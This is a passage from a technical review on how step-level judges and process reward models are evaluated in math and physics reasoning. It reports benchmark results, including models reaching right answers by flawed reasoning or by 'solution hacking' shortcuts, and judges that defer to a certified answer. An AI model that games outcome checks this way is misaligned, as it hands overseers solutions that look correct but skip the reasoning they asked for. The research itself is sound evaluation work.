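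A process reward model trained on rollout labels overrated a wrong step and underrated a correct one. It gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 40 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23.

To reduce the first kind of mistake, Xie and colleagues had a judge read the successful continuations. If a continuation reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step, they counted it as a failure for that step. This raised the labels' accuracy to between 67% and 71%. It also raised the trained model's average score from 30.4 to 44.3 on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first error that experts marked. But this method can't detect when a solver silently ignores a false step, and it doesn't help when a solver fails after a true one.

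### Keeping only the labels on which a judge and rollouts agree

The Qwen team trained similar models on labels from different sources and tested each model in two ways:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

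The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the *ProcessBench* differences are large. Rollout labels were good enough for training a model to choose answers, but much worse than human labels for training it to find errors.

The team then combined the rollouts with the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the error at the same step, which left only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these did far better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

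Agreement filtering removes many cases in which a strong solver recovers from an error, because the judge may mark the step wrong even though the continuations succeed. It also removes many sound steps after which the solver happened to fail. It can't remove steps that both methods mislabel, which is a real possibility here because the judge and the solvers all came from the Qwen family.

The Qwen team also compared yes-or-no labels with raw success rates before and after filtering. On 3 million unfiltered solutions, the two worked about equally well. After filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, the yes-or-no labels worked clearly better. The team's explanation is that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a correct step 0.6 because later steps are hard adds noise. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with filtered yes-or-no labels, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*.

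A filtered set is useful for training but unsuitable for testing the judge that helped filter it. Filtering removes every solution where the judge and the rollouts disagreed about the error's location, so the judge would appear close to perfect however accurate it really is.

### Training a judge on changes in success

*StepWiser* describes a judge trained using changes in the success rate. The judge reads the problem, the earlier reasoning and one new chunk of the solution, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict of positive or negative. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the rollout label and 0 when it doesn't.

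The researchers compared three rules for turning success rates into labels. The table applies each rule to the bad subtraction, which lowered the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25. The last two columns give *ProcessBench* scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on each rule's labels. The classifier, trained with ordinary supervised learning, gives a verdict without writing an analysis.

| A step is good if | Bad subtraction | *StepWiser* judge | Classifier |
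|---|---|---|---|
| Any continuation succeeds | good (0.25 > 0) | 53.8 | 38.9 |
| The success rate after it is more than 0.7 times the rate before | bad (0.25/0.75 = 0.33) | 60.5 | 35.7 |
| The success rate after it, plus 0.8 times the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is above zero | bad (0.25 − 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0) | **61.9** | 39.7 |

With the ratio rule, removing the written analysis lowered the judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9. Training on the unbalanced data, which had more positive labels than negative ones, also lowered the score.

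The case for labels based on change is weaker than the table suggests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the three rules gave 36.1, 36.2 and 34.8, so measuring change made little difference. Ratios are also noisy on hard questions. If the true success rate is one in eight and a step doesn't affect it, the ratio rule will still label the step bad about 37% of the time with two sets of 16 continuations. At a success rate of three in four, that falls to about 5%.

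The judge can also improve solutions as a model writes them. In one test, the model discarded each chunk that the judge rejected and tried again, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of math problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3% with the ratio rule and to 61.9% with the any-success rule.

The judge is asked whether the chunk contains an explicit error, but its training labels measure how the solver's chances of reaching the correct answer changed. A valid but unproductive approach can lower those chances, and training then rewards the judge for calling it a mistake. The *ProcessBench* results show that the judge still learned a good deal about real errors from these labels, probably because an error is a common cause of a sharp drop.

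### Judged importance against measured importance

Du and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell from the text which steps changed a solver's chances of success. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and sampled ten solutions to each problem from small Qwen3 models. They then had the model that wrote each solution continue it 50 times from each step.

Their main measure was how much a step changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer, whether right or wrong. By this measure, the bad subtraction in the pencil trace has a large positive importance because it makes the trace's wrong answer, 16, more likely. Its importance would be negative if they measured the chance of reaching the correct answer instead.

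Similar-looking steps could differ greatly in importance. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first time, it proposed rechecking the problem set-up, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of one point, which exposed a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

The judges were four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each received the question, the reference answer, the whole solution and the step, and estimated the step's importance on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained critics built from the same four models to predict success rates from the text.

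In the main test, only about 2% of steps were consequential, so accuracy would be misleading. The researchers instead used the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is high when the consequential steps are near the top of a judge's ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1 because the measured importance is noisy. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6.

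The best judge scored 0.065, well above chance but only about a ninth of the ceiling. Larger judges did better, so a frontier model might improve on this. Asking the judges for the probability of success after each step and subtracting consecutive answers gave scores at chance for every model size.

The trained critics did better, mainly on solutions with wrong answers:

| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
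|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Consequential steps among the top-ranked 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to recognise. The gap also depends on the definition of importance. When the researchers defined it as the change in the probability of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well, relative to chance, on right solutions as on wrong ones, though their overall PR-AUC was only 0.03 to 0.09. Most judges were at chance on this measure, but the researchers hadn't changed the prompt, which was still about the trace's own answer.

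These results don't show that judges are bad at recognising errors, because the judges weren't asked to do that. A judge can check whether 60 − 18 equals 48 from the text alone, but a step's importance depends on what the solver would probably have written instead, and the text of one solution contains little information about that.

### When are rollouts a fair test?

Rollouts are a fair test of a rating that is meant to forecast success, provided the judge knows which solver will continue. The solver matters because the same half-finished solution may be almost certain to succeed with QwQ-32B but doubtful with a much smaller model. If there are enough samples, the change in rollout estimates from one step to the next is also a fair test of ratings that are meant to measure progress.

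Rollouts don't directly measure whether a step is correct, so a judge can be right to reject 60 − 18 = 48 even if all eight continuations reach the correct answer, 14. A large drop in the success rate is a good reason to examine a step, but the step may use a valid method that the solver can't complete. If the rate doesn't drop, that is weak evidence that the step is sound, especially with a strong solver. On questions that the solver never answers correctly, it is no evidence, because the success rate is already zero and can't fall.

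Even in a fair test, a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because success rates estimated from a limited number of continuations are noisy. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a judge that knew them exactly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with estimates from eight continuations. If the true changes in success rate at each step had a standard deviation of 0.1, a judge that knew those changes exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.44 with the measured changes, or 0.77 with 50 continuations. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 could therefore be nearly perfect in a study that measures changes with eight continuations, but poor in a study of success rates.

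## How often does a right answer hide wrong reasoning?

In grade-school mathematics, a right answer nearly always comes from sound reasoning, but on some sets of olympiad problems, about half the right answers have come from solutions with at least one wrong step. Such solutions make final answers a less reliable check on the judge, because a judge that correctly marks them down appears to have made a mistake.

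### Rates by difficulty

*ProcessBench* gives the clearest figures. Experts looked for errors in 1,700 solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues took the problems from four sets and the solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers checked | Flawed traces | Share flawed | AUROC of a perfect step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.98 |
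| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 0.91 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 0.84 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 0.74 |

The last column is a calculation. Suppose a judge never errs about steps, scores every sound trace 1 and every flawed trace 0, and every wrong answer comes from a flawed trace. If a share f of the right answers have flawed traces, those traces tie with the wrong answers, so

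AUROC = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

A judge that ignored the steps and simply recognised right answers would score 1.00 on all four sets.

The share of flawed traces rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver was much worse than the others. The Qwen team found the same rise in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, where it checked the reasoning behind right answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

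One reason for the rise may be that sound solutions become rare on hard problems while lucky ones don't. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer in 3% of attempts at any problem. On an easy problem, where sound reasoning succeeds in another 60% of attempts, about 5% of right answers come from flawed reasoning. On a hard problem, where sound reasoning succeeds in only 3% of attempts, half do.

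An early estimate fits this explanation. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's right answers on MATH had incorrect or incomplete reasoning, and that the share was 30% at the hardest level. On questions where majority voting failed and only one of 256 attempts was right, about 30% of the right answers had flawed reasoning.

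Sampling more solutions therefore doesn't remove the problem, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. The measure most affected was pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer.

All these rates depend on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues include a missing justification if it affects the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof. The *ProcessBench* rates may also be too low, because the researchers discarded solutions on which too few annotators agreed, and annotators agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on sound ones.

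### Do newer models do better?

Models with similar answer accuracy can differ greatly in how often their reasoning is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited experienced olympiad contestants to grade the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems from 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

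Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested leading models on 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose the questions to invite flawed reasoning, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set.

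The same researchers sorted 131 flaws in the small model's solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and 21 were "miracle steps", where the right result appeared abruptly after reasoning that didn't lead to it.

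Memorized answers may explain some of the miracle steps. When the researchers asked the model for an answer with no reasoning, its 64 most likely replies included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws.

Larger models don't reliably have sounder reasoning behind their right answers. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), answer accuracy rose steadily with model size, but accuracy that also required valid steps didn't show the same steady rise. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the gap between answers and reasoning widened as models grew.

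More recent models still sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning on hard questions. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) had flawed reasoning.

### Shortcuts with no false step

A solution can also reach the right answer without a false step but skip the reasoning the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. In one of their examples, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope for a physics question. It got stuck on the derivation, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

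Another question gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory they expected. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, and many readers would accept the solution.

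The researchers had a panel of up to three models look for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The solutions came from eleven models released in 2025 and 2026. These are some of the results:

| Model | Answers that were right | Right answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
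| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. For only the strongest version of each model family, the rates were lower, at 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

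Newer versions usually took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of questions, the rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

These rates are approximate, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. When they used expert labels to correct an earlier detector's results for the three strongest models, the estimated rate in physics rose from about 13% to 22%.

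A second experiment suggests that models often can't replace a shortcut with a proper derivation. The researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline questions. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

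Ordinary step checking is a poor way to find shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 109 right answers reached by shortcuts and 117 reached without them. It flagged an error in 85.3% of the shortcut solutions, but also in 53.0% of the others. They report that about 42% of the flagged solutions were shortcuts (the checker's precision). The two flag rates imply about 60% in this sample, and 42% would fit a set in which about 31% of the solutions were shortcuts. Either precision is too low for the checker to identify shortcuts reliably.

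The researchers explain that a step checker looks for mistakes, and a numerical search done correctly contains none. This is why the checker passed 14.7% of the shortcuts. Its low precision is due more to the honest solutions, over half of which it flagged for local slips.

Outcome labels can't reveal this weakness in a judge. A judge of validity should pass every step of the prime search, and the final answer is labeled "right", so the ratings and the label match. A developer who wanted the judge to reward derivations couldn't tell from that match that it doesn't.

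### Can a better judge of steps get a worse result?

In best-of-N, a judge that catches flawed reasoning behind right answers loses accuracy only when no solution is sound. Suppose two of eight solutions to a hard question are right, both through flawed reasoning. A perfect judge of steps would reject all eight and choose at random, picking a right answer 25% of the time. A perfect judge of final answers would always pick a right one. If one of the two right solutions were sound, both judges would always pick a right answer.

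The Qwen team suspects this helps explain why training on rollout labels produced its best model for best-of-8 and its worst for finding errors, while training on human labels did the reverse.

Results on individual problem sets give this explanation only limited support. About 70% of the rollout-trained model's one-point lead in best-of-8 comes from Minerva Math, where its 4.8-point lead amounts to 13 questions. On OlympiadBench, where traces often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, the human-trained model led by 0.4 points. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that best-of-8 penalised good error detection, but much stronger evidence that best-of-8 failed to reward it.

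The team also tested reward models on the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The middle column shows how often each model found the first wrong step across all four problem sets combined. The last column gives best-of-8 accuracy with the product rule.

| Reward model | First error found | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B with Math-Shepherd labels | 4% | 64.3% |
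| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% | 64.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 21% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 7B with PRM800K labels | 33% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66% | 69.3% |

Training a Qwen 7B model on human labels instead of rollout labels raised the share of errors it found from 4% to 33%, but raised its best-of-8 accuracy by only 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 could conclude that the two versions were equally good judges.

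A judge can find more errors behind right answers without choosing fewer right answers, though. The Qwen team's two released models found the most errors and chose the most right answers. For most questions in these tests, if any of the eight solutions had a right answer, at least one was probably sound, so a strict judge could reject a lucky solution and still choose a right answer.

### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

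The outcome label can also be wrong when the reasoning is right. The reference answer may be mistaken, the question may allow more than one answer, or the checker may reject an equivalent expression. A judge that gives such a trace a high score appears to have missed an error.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists investigate apparent failures on six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed every question for which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong:

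| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference answer | Checker's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases. In one PHYBench case, its answer for the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), and the automatic checker gave it no credit because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

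Some questions had no single right answer. One from CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but didn't state which of two standard conventions to use. The resulting energies differ by a factor of four, so a solver could reason correctly and still fail to match the reference answer.

Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 (43%) of the 202 questions tested from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Other estimates are much lower. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty reference answers among 99 physics questions from the same exam, and Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of the items in their expert-marked sample. The counts differ partly because Ansari and colleagues include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers.

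Faulty reference answers do more damage as solvers improve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer that no solution matches, and every truly right answer comes from a sound trace:

| Solver's true accuracy | Traces labelled wrong | Sound traces among them | AUROC of a perfect step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 50 (9%) | 0.95 |
| 95% | 145 | 95 (66%) | 0.67 |

Wrong reference answers hardly matter for the weaker solver because it makes so many real mistakes. The stronger solver makes so few that most of its traces labelled wrong are sound solutions to questions with a wrong reference answer. If m is the share of sound traces among those labelled wrong, and f is again the share of flawed traces among those labelled right, the perfect judge's AUROC is 1 − (f + m)/2.

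A trace correctly labeled "wrong" can still be sound almost to the end. On one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. It then added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the factors. A judge could correctly rate nearly every step of such a trace highly.

If experts look for bad labels only in traces where the judge and the label disagree, their corrections can only increase the measured agreement, which makes the judge look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by also having experts review a random sample of traces where the judge and the label agree.

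### When does the outcome test lose little?

The outcome test works well on easy problems with reliable answers. At the 3.5% rate for GSM8K, traces with flawed reasoning but right answers would lower a perfect judge's AUROC by less than 0.02. Ren and colleagues flagged shortcuts in only 0.5% of solutions to easy mathematics problems. In the Qwen team's experiment, the model trained on the team's own rollout labels, which are derived from final answers, scored 74.0 for finding errors on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels, though it did far worse on the harder sets.

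Harmless errors also weaken the test little if the judge is meant to ignore them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces. In the reasoning models studied, most wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. The models checked a step soon after writing it about 19 times per trace, compared with 6 checks of a completed answer. A language model decided which steps were wrong, so the finding about wrong steps is less certain than one based on expert labels.

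For traces like these, a judge could rate only the steps that the final answer depends on. Abandoned mistakes would then no longer lower the score, so it should agree with the outcome label more often. But the judge would have to identify the abandoned steps, which could introduce new errors.

However, an error that doesn't change the answer can still do harm. One type in Mang and colleagues' list is a mistake that the question happens to hide, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer, but training a model on the solution would reward a mistake that can give wrong answers on other problems.

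In the *GRACE* benchmark, which tests whether reasoning stays faithful to supplied documents, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some, the model corrected its mistake. In others, it relied on facts learned in training instead of the documents, and those facts happened to be true. Relying on training this way would produce wrong answers whenever the documents differed from what the model had learned.

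Researchers can estimate how much hidden flaws weaken the test on their own questions by having experts mark a random sample of traces with right answers. If 10 of 50 are flawed, the estimated rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a perfect judge's AUROC would be about 0.90. One judge's lead of 0.02 over another would then be weak evidence that it rates steps better, because it may just give higher ratings to flawed solutions with right answers.

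## Does the judge check the steps or the answer?

Judges often rely heavily on the answer, even when their instructions tell them to check the reasoning. In one physics study, telling judges that a trace's wrong answer was correct lowered the share of flawed traces they flagged by 66 percentage points, although the traces hadn't changed. Judges can find bad steps, but they catch some kinds of error much better than others.

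A judge can do well on the outcome test by checking only the answer. Suppose it ignores the reasoning, solves the problem itself, and rates every step 1 if the trace's answer matches its own and 0 if it doesn't. If it solves 90% of questions and never reaches the same wrong answer as a trace, it gives a 1 to 90% of right answers and no wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10/2 = 0.95. Every rule for combining step ratings gives the same result, because all the steps in a trace have the same rating. Calculating AUROC within each question doesn't reveal that the judge ignores the reasoning either, because it does separate right answers from wrong ones.

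On problems where flawed reasoning often leads to right answers, a judge that checks only the answer can even score higher than a perfect judge of steps when ratings are compared with final answers. To tell the two judges apart, researchers have to vary the answer and the reasoning separately.

### Giving the judge the answer

Yeadon and colleagues kept their 237 physics traces fixed and varied what eight judges knew about the correct answer. The solvers made all the mistakes in the traces themselves. Physicists marked 174 of the traces, and two language models separately debated where the errors were in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

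The judges had to decide whether each trace contained an error and, if so, name the first wrong step. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

| What the judge saw besides the problem and trace | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-blind) | 0.637 | 26% |
| The reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| The reference answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 38% |
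| Its own answer-blind verdict, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 42% |

The certified answer helped judges notice that a trace was flawed more than it helped them find the flaw. It also made them more likely to name a step after the true first error, which they did in 35% of flawed traces, up from 21%. This would happen if judges worked backwards from a wrong answer.

The gain in detection came from traces with wrong answers, where certifying the correct answer raised recall (the share of flawed traces that the judge flagged) by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and at least one wrong step, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. The interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether certifying the answer lowered recall on these traces, but it excludes a gain close to 0.299. The prompt had warned the judges that a solution can reach the right answer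 and still contain a false step.

Weak judges benefited most from seeing the certified answer, since a judge can detect that two answers differ even if it can't check the physics. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, while Fable 5 reached 0.844. With the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer traces, almost matching Fable 5's 99%.

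The researchers got a similar result by showing judges the certified answer after they had committed to a verdict. Judges then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed-but-right ones. Revealing the answer also made judges withdraw more of their flags than simply asking them to reconsider did. The share withdrawn was 41 percentage points higher on sound traces and 19 points higher on flawed-but-right traces, where the flags had been correct.

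### The answer-only baseline

A simple program can show how much of a judge's score could come from the answer. It flags a trace if the final answer differs from the reference answer and passes it otherwise. On the physics traces, this program flags 83 of the 107 flawed traces and passes all 130 sound ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ (83/107 + 130/130) = 0.888

That is better than any of the eight judges scored without the answer, and better than their average with it. Yet the program flags none of the traces that reach the right answer through flawed steps, and it can't locate an error in any trace. A judge that scored 0.85 with the certified answer would be doing worse than this program, which uses no physics, even though the judge might look like a good checker of physics.

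The baseline program has no advantage on traces with correct final answers, because it passes all of them and so scores 0.50 in balanced accuracy. On these traces, the judges averaged 0.586 without seeing the correct answer and 0.597 with it. Knowing the answer made the judges more likely to pass any trace that matched it, which raised their accuracy on sound traces and lowered it on flawed ones.

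### Certifying the wrong answer

Traces with wrong answers and flawed traces with right answers may contain different kinds of error, which weakens the comparison between them. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed only the certified answer. For 82 flawed traces with wrong answers, they told seven of the judges that the trace's own answer was known to be correct. In the pencil problem, a judge would see the 16-pencil trace with 16 certified as the answer.

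With the false certificate, the flagging rate was 0.659 lower than with the true one (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711). It was also 0.389 below the answer-blind rate, so the false certificate made judges miss errors they could find without help. In 177 cases, an answer-blind judge had located the first error exactly. Judges passed the trace in only 2 of these cases with the true certificate, compared with 98 with the false one.

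The reverse swap made judges find errors in sound reasoning. The researchers took 50 sound traces and certified as correct a wrong answer that another solver had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the trace instead of the final answer. So a judge blaming a specific step isn't good evidence that it found the error by reading that step.

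With the false certificate, even strong judges flagged far fewer flawed traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%, and Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate changed least, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

Some deference to an answer certified as correct is reasonable, because in this dataset 16% of traces with right answers were flawed, compared with 45% of all traces. But the judges passed traces even after finding a real error in them. A judge's high score when it sees the reference answer also doesn't show how well it would perform without it. Wrong answers can be certified as correct outside experiments too, since some benchmarks have faulty reference answers and a solver can reproduce them.

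A similar dependence appears when judges check software commands instead of reasoning. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges of the values that AI agents pass to software tools, such as the ID of a rental car. When they hid the source of the correct value but left a wrong value visible, all four judges tended to score the wrong value higher than the correct one, with AUROCs between 0.27 and 0.40. In another test, they took 59 wrong values and added text containing each one. Three judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2.

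Judges don't always follow the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges of factual answers tended to ignore a swapped reference answer when it contradicted what they had learned in training, but followed it reliably when it agreed. This may explain part of the difference from the physics result, because a judge is less likely to have learned a firm answer to a research-level physics problem than to a question about a well-known fact.

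### What was wrong with the 24 flawed-but-right traces?

Most of the errors in these traces didn't matter to the answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by their role in the solution and averaged the judges' recall for each group:

| Role of the error | Traces | Flagged, answer-blind | Flagged with certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired later | 8 | 45% | 36% |
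| In a side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| A numerical or algebraic error that left the result unchanged | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one trace from the third group, a wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out. In the fourth group, one question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The solver argued that the amplitude falls instead of addressing the frequency, but the frequency falls too. The other question asked how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The solver wrongly treated two of them as equal, but both are below 14 (about 11.79 and 11.85), so the count was still right.

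Recall didn't improve with the certified answer in any group, so harmless errors alone don't explain the lack of a gain. But two traces are far too few to show how judges handle the most worrying case, a right answer that the reasoning fails to support. The labels are also less certain here than elsewhere, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. The people and models who looked for errors also knew the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle mistakes in traces that matched it.

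Harmless errors are also common in *ReasoningFlow*, where Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. A judge that passes a trace with such an error may have missed it or decided that it didn't matter. The swap experiment avoids this ambiguity because all 82 traces had wrong answers.

### Damaging the reasoning and keeping the answer

Another way to separate the two is to edit sound solutions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) did this to test CoT-Pass@k, a measure of reasoning that Wen and colleagues proposed as a stricter version of pass@N (also written pass@k). Under CoT-Pass@k, a right answer counts only if a judge also approves its chain of thought (the trace), so the measure is useful only if the judge can recognise bad reasoning.

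Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with correct final answers from two small Qwen3.5 models. The problems came from five sets of competition and school-exam mathematics in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four edited copies of each solution, and three judges each evaluated every version three times using the original CoT-Pass@k prompt, which puts "a strong emphasis on the reasoning process". A solution passed if a judge approved it more often than it rejected it.

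The second column shows each edit applied to a sound solution of the pencil problem. The other columns give the share of solutions each judge accepted.

| Version | Pencil equivalent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60 − 18 = 42; 42 ÷ 3 = 14; answer 14 | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One middle number changed | 60 − 18 = 43; 42 ÷ 3 = 14; answer 14 | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
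| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 60 − 18 = 42; answer 14 | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Only the final answer changed | 60 − 18 = 42; 42 ÷ 3 = 14; answer 15 | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 60 − 18 = 42; 42 ÷ 3 = 15; answer 15 | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing a number in the middle of the trace had no detectable effect on any judge. Changing only the final answer lowered the acceptance rate by 75 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 64 points for Qwen3.6. Both judges accepted more solutions when the wrong value replaced the right one throughout the trace than when it appeared only in the final answer, even though the first version contains more errors.

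These rates show how a judge can pass an outcome test without noticing damaged reasoning. Counting solutions that a judge didn't accept as flagged gives the following balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Unedited against wrong final answer | Unedited against changed middle number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| R1-distill | 0.60 | 0.49 |

R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter judge that Wen and colleagues used, behaved differently from the other two. It accepted most solutions whatever the edit, including 71% of those with a wrong final answer. It also accepted fewer solutions, not more, when the wrong answer ran throughout the trace. Its verdicts were also unstable. Of the unedited solutions that received three verdicts, 22% got a mix of approvals and rejections. Its main problem seems to be that it rarely rejects anything, so its results are weaker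 evidence of whether it relies on the answer.

The judges may have accepted changed middle numbers because they looked like typing slips. In the pencil version, the solver writes 43 but continues with 42, so a sensible teacher might let it go. The edits were small, and the researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on the changed numbers. But they argue that leniency toward slips can't explain why two judges were more willing to accept a wrong answer when it appeared throughout the trace. They also found that judges accepted at least 86% of solutions with a changed middle number, however large the change was.

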